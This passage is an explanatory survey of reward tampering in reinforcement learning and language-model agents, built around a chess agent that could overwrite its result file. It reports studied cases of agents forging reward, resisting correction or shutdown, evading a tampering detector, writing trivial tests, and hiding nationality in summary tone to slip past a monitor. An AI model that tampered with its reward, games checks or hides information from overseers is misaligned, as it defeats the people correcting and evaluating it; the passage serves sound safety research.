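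The known drawback is the *monotonicity principle*. The bridge transform can show that the world runs a computation but never that it doesn't, since a closer look might reveal one. As a result, running more computations can never make things worse. The destruction of the universe is always the worst outcome, and adding a separate world full of suffering does no harm. An agent that cares only about its own experiences treats its death as the worst outcome, and Kosoy and Appel note that this gives it a reason to resist shutdown. In chess, a lost game could never be worse than no game, so a losing system would gain nothing by wrecking the game before it ended. But human preferences don't seem to follow this principle, and in a later comment Kosoy called the conflict the strongest objection to the theory.

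Ogren's version removes the principle by keeping, roughly, only the possibilities in which the world runs as few computations as the agent's beliefs allow. Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar step and expected it to harm learning, because describing the world in finer detail would no longer reliably narrow down which computations it runs. Their own version covers only finite sets of states and programs. They left open how to define value when the physics behind a concept like "diamond" involves chance, and they had not yet proved how quickly such an agent would learn.

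## Removing the gain from tampering

A designer can write down an objective about the game and still train an agent on a number that code computes from a file. If the agent can reach the file, the designer can try to restrict access, but a capable enough agent may get around the restrictions. The designer can instead leave the file accessible and change what the agent optimises, so that it gains nothing by editing the file.

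*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021, first released in 2019) examines when removing the gain from tampering succeeds. It analyzes designs that other researchers had proposed and identifies the incentive each one removes and the assumptions it depends on.

### Causal influence diagrams

Their tool is the *causal influence diagram*, a drawing of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the quantities it maximises and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means that one thing can affect another. A dotted arrow into a square shows what the agent knows when it decides. For a chess agent that can write to its file, the solid arrows form two paths:

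```
action → position → file → reward
action → file → reward
```

An agent has an *instrumental goal* to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event would increase its reward. In the diagram, this requires a path of arrows from a decision through the event to a reward. If there is no such path, the agent has no instrumental goal to cause the event. A path doesn't prove that the agent has one, because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible.

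Everitt and colleagues separate two kinds of tampering. *Reward function tampering* changes the code that computes the reward, the code's output or the feedback that trains the code, as when a self-driving car installs its own update to make its reward always maximal. *Input tampering* changes the information the code receives, as when a car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to have arrived.

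Game records belong mainly to the second kind, because reward code might read the file, the log of moves or the display to determine who won. The best-known remedy for reward function tampering does not protect these records.

### Judging plans by the current reward function

The paper's running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them. The designer wants diamonds, and no rocks, in a goal area. The reward at each step is

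```
reward = d × (diamonds in goal area) + r × (rocks in goal area)
```

The designer intends *d* to be 1 and *r* to be −1, but their starting values are swapped, so the agent earns reward for rocks. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both numbers. The grid also has one square for *d* and one for *r*, and stepping on either flips the sign of that number. An agent that maximises the reward it will receive sets both to 1 and then collects both rocks and diamonds.

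In the diagram, an action can affect later rewards through the objects in the grid or through *d* and *r*. In 2007 Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of themselves, proposed a way to remove the path through *d* and *r*. The agent predicts the outcome of each plan and scores it with its current reward function, even for times when it expects to have a different one. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-RF optimization* (RF stands for reward function). So an agent that now values only rocks gains nothing by making its future self value diamonds too.

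Changing *d* and *r* still affects where the rocks end up, because it changes what the agent will do later. An agent that takes this into account has reason to protect its current reward function from everyone, including the user. In the grid, it avoids the user and gathers rocks.

The designer can remove this path as well by having the agent plan as if it will keep following its current reward function, even though it may not. Such an agent neither avoids the user nor seeks out the squares for *d* and *r*. In this grid, its direct route crosses the user's square, so the user corrects the function and the agent gathers diamonds. But the agent also won't protect a good reward function from accidents.

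This design assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The design also assumes that the function scores states of the world and not its own future settings. The agent that protects its function must also assume that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might alter the function just to learn from the user's reaction.

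The design fails for a chess file even when all these assumptions hold. Suppose the current reward function returns 1 when the file shows a win. The agent predicts that overwriting the file will make it show a win, applies the current function to that prediction and gets 1, all without changing the code. A comment on the online post *clarifying wireheading terminology* makes the same point more generally, saying that current value functions may assign a high value to tampering with whatever feeds the reward.

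### Rewarding what the agent believes

A second version of the grid shows input tampering. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. The agent can visit special squares to stick a picture of a diamond or a rock over part of its camera lens. A fifth picture clears the lens. The agent gets the most reward by covering all four parts of its view with pictures of diamonds and going to the goal area.

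The path here runs from the action to the lens, to the view, and then to the reward. Hibbard's remedy for the delusion box was to compute reward from the agent's model of the world. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the reward function takes as input the agent's *belief state*, a summary of what its past actions and observations imply. An agent that remembers sticking a picture on its lens should not believe it is looking at a diamond.

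In this case, the diagram alone can't rule out the incentive to tamper, because a path still runs from the action through the lens and the view to the belief and the reward. The incentive disappears only if the agent's beliefs are accurate. If an agent updates by Bayes' rule, the belief it expects to hold on average after an action equals the probability it now gives to the outcome if it takes that action. It therefore can't expect evidence it knows is forged to make it more confident of a win. If the reward is the agent's belief that it won fairly, overwriting the file gains it nothing, as under objective (b).

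The diagrams show a new target for tampering, the predictive model that produces the agent's beliefs. One model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), while a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function based on the first number would then rank the two states in the opposite order, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to stop anyone from retraining its model. As before, the designer can have the agent plan as if the model would stay the same.

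Two more conditions are harder to meet. The reward function has to interpret the belief state correctly, or the agent can gain reward from beliefs that the function misinterprets. The agent's observations also have to reveal, at least sometimes, how the task is going. For a model trained to predict observations, distinguishing diamonds from pictures of diamonds helps only if the difference will show up later. In the grid, the difference can show up because the agent can clear its lens and look again. But a forged chess file may never be corrected, and if nothing the agent sees later depends on whether the win was real, a model that treats the forgery as a win predicts just as well as one that doesn't.

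Everitt and colleagues also consider rewards based on the full history of the agent's actions and observations. If a fixed plan reliably does the task, some reward function rewards only following that plan. In the second grid, the plan is to step up, step right and stop. But a designer who knows the plan can program it directly. A useful reward function would have to recognise honest play that nobody planned, which for chess again means distinguishing moves from edits.

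### A signal that reports on reward

Russell's remedy in *Human Compatible* is that the reward signal should provide information about reward, not be the reward itself. If AlphaGo++ worked this way, it would lose information about how well it was doing by taking over the signal, and would gain nothing. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) proposes a similar agent, which uses the signal to learn a utility function. A constraint on the agent's actions removes its remaining incentive to wirehead. The constraint depends on the agent's own beliefs, so the designer doesn't have to list which actions count as wireheading.

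The remedy requires the agent to represent the true reward and the signal as two separate variables, where ordinary reinforcement learning has only one. The agent also needs a rule for how likely each signal is, given each reward. The designer has to supply this rule because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, the agent never observes the true reward and so can't learn the rule from its own data.

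A wrong rule can restore the incentive to tamper. Suppose the designer's rule is that the file shows a win 99% of the time after a win and 1% of the time after a loss, with no allowance for edits. If the agent gives itself a 30% chance of winning and then overwrites the file, seeing the forged win raises its belief that it won to about 98%. After several such games, the agent will conclude that overwriting the file is an excellent way to win at chess. If the rule were instead that an overwritten file shows a win regardless of the result, seeing the forged win would leave the agent's belief at 30%.

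In the grid of rocks and diamonds, an agent of this kind that knows the user's corrections are trustworthy goes straight to the user and then gathers diamonds. But an agent trying to learn the true reward also has a reason to interrogate the user, and one with a bad rule for interpreting corrections may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

One alternative doesn't require specifying the rule. The agent pursues the reward function that the user *would* have given it if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have asked for diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. To make this prediction, it must have learned how users respond when nobody manipulates them.

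### Feedback made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated 3D world in which the reward is stored in objects that the agent can move. A *register* consists of two blocks, and the distance between them along one axis is the number the agent receives. The system repositions one block whenever it writes a new number, so moving that block corrupts a single reading, while moving the other block corrupts every later reading too.

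In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 but ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first. An agent trained on the reward in the register ignored the apples, went straight to the blocks and carried them around. An agent that learned by imitating a demonstrator collected apples and left the blocks alone, even though the demonstrator's advice also reached it through a register.

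*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tests a new training method in this world. The method replaces reward with *approval*, a supervisor's score for an action. The score already accounts for the action's long-term consequences, so the agent only learns to choose the highest-scoring action at each step. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently, carries out one and asks the supervisor to score the other. Training uses only that score.

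Suppose the supervisor would give 1 for collecting an apple and 0 for pushing a block, but pushing a block adds 10 to the next score. The agent currently does each half the time.

| Action the agent asks about | Score if it also takes that action | Average score if it samples the two separately |
|---|---|---|
| Collect an apple | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Push a block | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With separate samples, the extra points go to both actions equally, so the difference between them is again the 1 point the supervisor intended. Uesato and colleagues prove that for one common training algorithm, the average update is then the same as it would be without tampering.

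The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about, but some tampering doesn't. If pushing a block added 10 only to scores for pushing blocks, and the agent pushed with probability *p*, then asking about pushing would return 10*p* on average. Training would favour pushing over collecting apples whenever *p* was above 0.1. Uesato and colleagues suspect that a weaker form of their guarantee could hold while such actions stay rare, but they didn't prove it. If tampering replaces every score with the same number, no method can learn anything from the scores.

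An episode counted as tampering if the number in the register ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The approval agents learned through two standard algorithms, Q-learning and policy gradients.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reward with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
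| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward from outside the simulated world | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often an agent with no reason to tamper disturbs the blocks by accident, and the best decoupled agent matches that rate. But most of the improvement comes from approval alone. An approval agent considers only its next score, so it won't cross the room to reach a block, though it will grab one near its path. Decoupling removes much of this remaining tampering.

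Penalising edits can fail because an agent may learn to evade detection. The tampering detector caught every episode of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it learned to move between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without the detector stopping it.

### Blocking the camera

In Camera Dropbox, an agent needs several steps to gain from tampering. The environment is a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole monitored by a camera. The agent earns 1 for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera detects a box going in. The designers want only one box in the hole, but the agent can earn the reward twice by first blocking the camera with a box.

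*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this grid to test a training method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. For each action, the agent receives the immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, and training never credits an action with rewards that come later. The influence diagram therefore has no path from an action through later states to anything the agent maximises. Blocking the camera brings no immediate reward, and the overseer doesn't favour it, so the agent has no reason to do it.

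*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from data the MONA team released. With ordinary training, in 91.5% of cases the agent blocked the camera and scored twice, and in 7.7% it behaved as intended. With MONA, the figures were 0.0% and 99.9%. MONA also stopped the cheating when Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always cheated, so it does more than keep an agent from discovering how to cheat.

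MONA was also tested on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. Under ordinary training, it learned to write one trivial test ten times. When asked for code to sort a list, for example, it tested only a list that was already in order, so its code could pass by returning the list unchanged. With MONA, the model earned less training reward but did better on tests it hadn't written.

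MONA's benefit depends on where the approval comes from. In another task, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision in the invented data. When approval was based on the outcome of a frozen model's decision, MONA stopped working, and the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries.

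A more basic problem with using MONA for a chess agent is that overwriting a file takes only one step. If the immediate reward depends on the file, the agent is rewarded as soon as it overwrites it. The overseer would have to recognise the edit and disapprove strongly enough to cancel that reward. MONA may also make the agent a weaker player. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's "Move 37" against Lee Sedol, which top players at first took for a blunder, would be difficult or impossible to learn this way, because no human overseer would have seen its value.

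### Language-model agents in 2026

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, converted a set of grid worlds for safety research into text and had language models play them. In one, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes, but it can also alter its view so that every tomato looks watered. GPT-5-mini averaged a reward of 13.3, but its score for tomatoes actually watered was 3.4. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 10.7 and 3.6. One version of Qwen3 scored 5.0 on both, so it showed no sign of tampering, though it didn't water many tomatoes.

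These numbers are weak evidence about what the models were pursuing, because the prompts gave only the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions. A model that doesn't know its task is to water tomatoes is hardly cheating when it does something else. Çağatan and Zhao tested whether stating the goal matters, using a different world where a boat is supposed to complete laps. Telling a Qwen3 model the goal raised its true score from −9 to 22, but a reasoning version reached 48 without being told.

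They also trained smaller Qwen models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, directly on the reward, which widened the gap between the reward and the true score. The models were competent enough at the start to find a rewarding habit quickly, and they settled into it before finding the intended behaviour. Larger models, finer credit for individual actions, prompts to explore and more randomness in training didn't fix this. But all of these changes leave the reward dependent on what the agent sees, so they don't test belief-based rewards or decoupled approval.

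### Where the true signal comes from

In the successful experiments, someone had already solved the problem of recognising the task. The approval scores in the apple world came from a network trained with direct access to the true rewards, and those in Camera Dropbox came from a policy computed to be optimal for the designers' intended reward. These experiments show that good judgements can still guide an agent when the channel is insecure or a shortcut is tempting, but the judgements came from a source the agent could not affect.

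Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers, trained on examples to predict intended behaviour and cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. Heath notes that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat, so the absence of cheating may be weak evidence of safety.

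A chess agent with access to its file would face the same difficulty. Rewarding the agent's beliefs works only if it has a belief about the game that is separate from its belief about the file. Russell's remedy requires the same separation between the reward and the signal, and an overseer who approves the agent's actions has to know whether a change to the file was a move in the game. If the agent or the overseer learned what a win is only from correct files, that training did not require them to separate the game from the file.

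## Choosing where planning takes place

A chess program doesn't need to distinguish moves from edits if its planner never considers an edit. Whether the planner can consider one depends on what produces the futures it compares. Fixed code can compute those futures from the rules of the game, or a trained network can predict them.

### AlphaZero's search

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself. It combines a rules engine with a neural network, as Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, explain. Given a position, the network returns a probability for each move, which is a first guess at what is worth examining, and a value from −1 to 1, which estimates the result of the game. Before each move, the program builds a tree of continuations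 by running simulations, 800 per move during training. Each simulation works like this:

1. It starts at the current position, the root of the tree.
2. It follows moves down the tree, always taking the move with the highest score, until it reaches a position that the tree doesn't contain yet.
3. The engine computes the new position. If the game is over there, the engine supplies the result. Otherwise the network estimates it.
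4. The program updates the visit count and average value of every move it followed.

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the score in full. Slightly simplified, it is

```
score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)
```

Q is the move's average value so far, P is the network's probability for it, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The factor c starts at 1.25 and grows very slowly.

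Suppose White can mate by moving the rook to e8, but the network gives that move a probability of 0.05 and none of the first 100 simulations tried it. The move's score is 0 + 1.25 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.63. A quiet pawn move with a probability of 0.4, an average value of 0.5 and 60 visits scores 0.58, so the next simulation tries the rook move. The engine finds that Black is in check with no legal reply and returns 1, and most later simulations try the same move. In a match, AlphaZero then plays the move with the most visits.

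The network has an output for each of 4,672 ways of moving a piece. In this position only 20 are legal, so the program sets the other 4,652 probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. It excludes illegal moves this way at every position in the tree. The root is the actual position, and the engine computes every other position by applying a legal move to an earlier one. Unless the engine has a bug, the tree therefore contains only positions that legal play can reach. None of the 4,672 outputs means "write to the file", and the positions in the tree can't represent the file's contents, so more computing power makes the tree bigger without adding a branch in which the file is edited.

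### MuZero's search

MuZero, AlphaZero's successor, searches without a rules engine. One network turns the observations so far into a list of numbers, the *hidden state*. In chess, its input is the last 100 board positions, which are needed to predict draws correctly. A second network takes a hidden state and a move and predicts the next hidden state and any immediate reward. A third takes a hidden state and predicts move probabilities and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a position. The search works almost as it does in AlphaZero, but with predicted hidden states in place of positions.

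| | AlphaZero | MuZero |
|---|---|---|
| What follows a move | The engine computes the next position | A network predicts the next hidden state |
| Legal moves | The program removes illegal moves everywhere in the tree | The program removes illegal moves only at the root |
| End of the game | The engine stops the simulation and supplies the result | The search can continue past checkmate, using the network's predictions |

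MuZero can therefore search a line in which a rook jumps over a pawn, as long as the first move is legal. It rarely does, because the network quickly learns to give almost no probability to moves that never occur in its training games.

Training unrolls the model for five moves of a recorded game and adds up its errors:

```
loss = Σ (reward error + value error + policy error) + penalty for large weights
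```

MuZero's loss compares predicted rewards with the rewards received, predicted values with the result of the game, and predicted move probabilities with the visit counts from later searches. It doesn't compare hidden states with board positions, so two positions with the same prospects could share a hidden state, and some hidden states may not correspond to any position. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero still matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

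The check at the root is enough to keep MuZero from editing a chess file, since only legal moves leave the program. But suppose a designer added an action that overwrites the file, and based the reward on what the file showed. After a few tries, the model would predict a high reward for that action. Training would also not require the model to represent a forged win differently from an earned one, because both lead to the same reward, value and policy predictions. Objective (b) needs that distinction, because it counts a win only if every change to the file was a legal move.

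A later version, EfficientZero, adds another error term, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes as the squared difference between the predicted hidden state and the state computed from the next real observation. This ties the predicted states more closely to what the system observes. If the system observes only the file, it still cannot tell a forged win from an earned one.

### How accurate the learned model is

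*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested MuZero's models on three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. The researchers trained 30 agents on each of the first two tasks and 20 on Breakout. For many sequences of actions, they compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the sequence would actually earn.

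The predictions were almost exact over very short sequences. The error grew with length, even when the agent's own policy chose the actions and the sequence was no longer than those in training. It also grew as the actions became less typical of the agent. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training made very inaccurate predictions for the better policies that the same agents learned later.

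He and colleagues then let the agents search the model without the network's move probabilities, and with random continuations in place of its value estimates. This "free search" failed completely on the spacecraft and Breakout. When they restored the move probabilities, planning did better than the network's choices without search on the pole and the spacecraft, but not in Breakout. Move probabilities save time in any search. In MuZero they also seem to keep the search among familiar actions, where the model is more accurate.

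None of these tasks is a board game, and MuZero's model of Go appears to be much better. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero kept up with AlphaZero at Go even when both searched for ten seconds a move, about a hundred times longer than in training. The results of He and colleagues are more relevant to unusual actions. AlphaZero's search excludes illegal moves by rule. Below the root of its search tree, MuZero has only a learned habit of avoiding them, and its model's predictions are least reliable for the actions it has learned to avoid. If an agent could edit the file but had never done so, its model could predict a result that was better or worse than the real one.

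### Actions that work only in a dream

A system can also practise inside a learned model, which researchers call training in imagination or in a dream. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) did this with a scenario from the video game *Doom* in which monsters shoot fireballs across a room. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. They recorded 10,000 episodes of random play and trained one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers. A second network learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent was about to die. They then trained a small controller entirely on the second network's predictions.

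In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the imagined monsters from shooting at all in some episodes. If a fireball started to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. Moving this way has no such effect in the real game. The learned model was only approximate, and the controller also received the model's whole internal state, which Ha and Schmidhuber compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

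To address this, they made the dream less predictable. A setting called *temperature* controls how much randomness goes into each prediction. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each for 100 episodes of the real game.

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
| 1.00 | 1145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
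| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game, and the best entry on the public leaderboard scored 820. So a controller with a nearly perfect score in the dream did slightly worse than chance in the real game. At the first row's temperature of 0.10, though, the imagined monsters never shoot, no matter what the controller does. The controller had nothing to exploit or learn from, so this isn't really cheating. Raising the temperature makes tricks less reliable, but too much randomness makes the dream too hard to learn from.

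The vanishing fireballs resemble a forged win, since in both cases the agent gets its score without doing the task. But the fireball trick fails outside the dream, so a designer who tests the agent in the real game will notice, whereas overwriting a chess file also works on the real computer. A more accurate model would eliminate the fireball trick, but it would also be better at predicting that the overwrite will succeed.

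Newer agents mostly try to make the model more accurate. The Dreamer agents merge Ha and Schmidhuber's two networks into one jointly trained model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). *DreamTest* (2026) describes the model's state as having a random component, which one part of the model infers from real observations while another learns to predict it without them. Only the predicting part runs in imagination.

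Dreamer 4 (*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, 2025) trains its world model with an objective meant to stop errors from building up over long imagined sequences. It learns first from videos with recorded actions, then adds a policy and a reward model, and only then improves the policy in imagination. Starting with a trained policy probably helps for the reason He and colleagues found: it keeps practice close to behaviour that the model predicts well. But the imagined reward is also a prediction, so if the rewards in the training data came from a file, the agent practises getting the file to show a high reward.

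World models still have difficulty simulating long sequences. *Context Compaction for World Models* (2026) had agents explore new virtual worlds for 512 steps and tested how well their models predicted any room the agents returned to. All four models made good use of earlier frames when their memory held real ones, but two designs lost almost all of this ability when it held the models' own predicted frames.

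### An agent in a sealed room

Since better models don't remove the incentive to overwrite a file, some researchers deliberately leave part of the world out of the planner's model. In *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021) start from AIXI's incentive to take control of whatever supplies its reward. Their alternative is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), first published in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*.

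BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps give no reward. BoMAI maximises only the reward of the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, who can't leave until the episode is over, so nothing that happens outside can raise that reward.

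However, BoMAI has to learn this, and Cohen and colleagues noticed that it could learn something else instead. The rewards of a finished episode are "set in silicon", in a memory cell, and BoMAI might trick the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the cell. BoMAI could model the reward as the number the operator gives or as the number the computer has stored. If nobody has ever altered the memory, both models fit everything BoMAI has seen, just as an objective about the file and an objective about the game fit the same training games.

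The solution is to penalise models for the memory they use during an episode. Each model is a program that predicts observations and rewards. It can use unlimited working memory between episodes but only ℓ cells during one, and its prior weight is proportional to β^ℓ, where β is less than 1. A program that tracks how the outside world responds to BoMAI during an episode needs cells for that, while one that treats the outside world as frozen until the door opens does not. If β is ½, a model that needs 20 more cells than another starts with about a millionth of its weight. BoMAI plans with the single most probable model.

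Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. A model is harmless if the reward it predicts doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI caused during the episode. The proof assumes that any sufficiently accurate model that is not harmless takes more memory than a perfectly accurate model of the world. They support this assumption with the observation that, among the better agents on a public leaderboard, those for larger environments used more memory. This makes the assumption plausible but is far from a test of it. The theorem also gives no date by which BoMAI becomes safe, and it assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer. It applies to an algorithm that needs far too much computation to run.

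The room and the prior limit how far BoMAI would go to get its reward, but its objective is still the reward, so the guarantee wouldn't make it a chess player with the right objective. A model can count as harmless even if it recommends having the operator change the stored reward without leaving the room, because that plan involves no outside event. BoMAI also has reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct.

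### Planning in an altered copy of the world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, leaves the learned model accurate and changes a copy of it. The agent learns how the world works, builds a *planning world* that differs from the real one in specified ways, finds the best action there and carries it out in reality. One of his agents has a stop button that works in reality but does nothing in its planning world, so the agent has no direct reason to keep people from pressing it.

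Another agent makes paperclips and has a terminal through which people can update its reward function. In its planning world, nothing entered at the terminal changes the function. The effect is the same as judging plans by the current reward function, but Holtman's method can remove other influences too.

For chess, a designer could start with a learned model of the whole computer and remove the link between file edits and the reward. In that planning world, overwriting the file would take time and earn no reward. AlphaZero's rules engine is an extreme case, a planning world that contains only chess.

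The method assumes that the learned model predicts the world reasonably well and that the designer can find the link that needs cutting. In a model like MuZero's, no known part of the hidden state represents the file. Holtman considers planning worlds that are almost a black box, where the reward function can read only the sensor values arriving in the computer's input registers. The agent then has reason to tamper with the sensor or the registers.

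He suggests capping the reward per step, so that no plan can earn more than some total B, and putting alarms around the sensor and the computer. If a plan to tamper has a 99% chance of avoiding the alarms, and the penalty for setting one off is 200 × B, the expected penalty is 1% of that, or 2 × B, which is more than the plan could gain. These figures also depend on the agent's model, since an agent that is wrongly certain of avoiding the alarms expects no penalty.

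An agent that is indifferent to a record can still damage it as a side effect. An agent that doesn't care what the terminal sends could take the terminal apart for scrap metal, and a chess agent that plans as if the file had no effect on its reward might delete the file to free disk space. The altered world it plans in can also mislead the agent about how people will behave. In simulations that Holtman describes, people in the planning world attack the agent because their terminal doesn't work, and the agent behaves oddly in the real world as a result.

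### What a confined search leaves open

AlphaZero's engine determines which positions are in the tree, but it supplies a result only where a game ends. For other positions, the value comes from the network, which learned it from the results of training games. Some of those results didn't come from the rules of chess, because Silver and colleagues cut off training games that went on too long and scored them as draws.

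Suppose a bug had recorded those games as wins for White. The network would have learned to value positions in which White can drag the game out, and the search would have favoured them. Every move would be legal and no branch would contain an edited file, yet the program would be pursuing a goal that came from an error in its training records. The engine would correct the mistake only in lines that the search followed to the end of the game. Confining the search therefore limits the plans the program can consider, but its preferences among them still come from training.

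A language-model agent with a command line has no engine restricting what it can plan. It plans by generating text, and it can generate "overwrite the file" as easily as "rook to e8". It learned what commands do largely from text by people who use computers, so its prediction that an overwrite will work is usually right.

The designer can still check moves at the root, as in MuZero, by giving the agent a single tool that accepts only legal moves. If the agent keeps command-line access, whether it overwrites the file depends on what it learned to pursue.

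## Choosing training data that separates the state from the record

The goal a chess agent learns depends largely on its training games and on what earned reward in them. In ordinary training, a won position and a file showing a win always occur together, so the games contain no evidence about which of the two matters.

We can work this out in odds. Imagine an ideal learner that tries to infer from its rewards what its designer is rewarding. It considers two hypotheses, that reward follows the game and that reward follows the file, and it starts at 9 to 1 in favour of the file. After each episode, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in favour of the game by

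```
P(observed reward | reward follows the game) / P(observed reward | reward follows the file)
```

When White wins and the file shows it, both hypotheses give a reward of 1 the same probability. The ratio is 1, so the odds don't change. The odds do change if someone forges a win in the file and the agent receives 0. With occasional errors in the reward, the probability of a 0 might be 0.9 if reward follows the game and 0.09 if it follows the file, so this separating case multiplies the odds in favour of the game by ten.

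| Training so far | Odds, game to file |
|---|---|
| None | 1 to 9 |
| A million ordinary games | 1 to 9 |
| The same, plus one separating case | 10 to 9 |
| The same, plus two separating cases | 100 to 9, or about 11 to 1 |

The reward of 0 has to come from something other than the file. If the reward code had read the forged file, it would have returned 1. A reward of 1 has a probability of 0.1 if reward follows the game and 0.91 if it follows the file, so the odds that reward follows the game rather than the file would have fallen from 1:9 to about 1:82.

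### What gradient descent does instead

Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts the weights of a single network in whatever direction raises reward. Unlike Bayesian updating, it doesn't keep a list of hypotheses with probabilities, so nothing in it corresponds to odds of 9 to 1, and a separating case has no fixed strength as evidence.

Part of the argument still holds. If two networks give the same output for every training input, they earn the same reward, and no amount of that data can favour either. But ordinary games affect training more than the table shows, because they strengthen whatever computation produced the winning move. A network that already relies on the file may therefore come to rely on it more.

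Separating cases can also have no effect. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each question came with a hint suggesting one of four answers. Only correct answers earned reward, whatever the hint. The hint is a kind of record of the answer, and every question with a wrong hint is a separating case with a correct label.

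| How often the training hint was right | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 of 3 |
| 25% | 0 of 3 |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

Each run used 1,600 questions, so the 50% runs contained about 800 wrong hints, and one model still learned to follow the hints. Models that trained without hints got 99% of the test questions right, so the task wasn't too hard.

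The training algorithm may explain this. It takes eight answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all eight follow a wrong hint, they all score 0, so none is above average and the model learns nothing from the question. If one of the eight ignores the hint and does the sum, the algorithm reinforces that answer strongly. A model that picks up the habit of following hints early enough may therefore stop producing the answers that would correct it. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the general point that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward function evaluates.

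Soubki and colleagues track such habits with the *Price equation*, which the biologist George Price published in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the average value of a trait. For a trait that anyone can read off a response, such as following the hint, it is

```
change in the trait's average = Cov(w, s)
```

Here *s* is 1 if a response follows the hint and 0 otherwise, and *w* is the factor by which a training step multiplies that response's probability. Suppose half of all responses follow the hint. If a step makes those responses 10% more likely on average and the others 10% less likely, the covariance is 0.05, and hint-following rises from 50% to 55%. The increase is the same whether following the hint caused the higher reward or merely accompanied it. The equation accounted for the measured changes to within 0.016, but it can only explain changes after they happen, not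 forecast a training run.

### The box and the camera

Even a designer who can create any number of cases that separate the state from the record faces a limit. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) illustrates it with a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to an agent as its reward. The agent has to decide whether the reward is the number on the box or the number that the camera reads.

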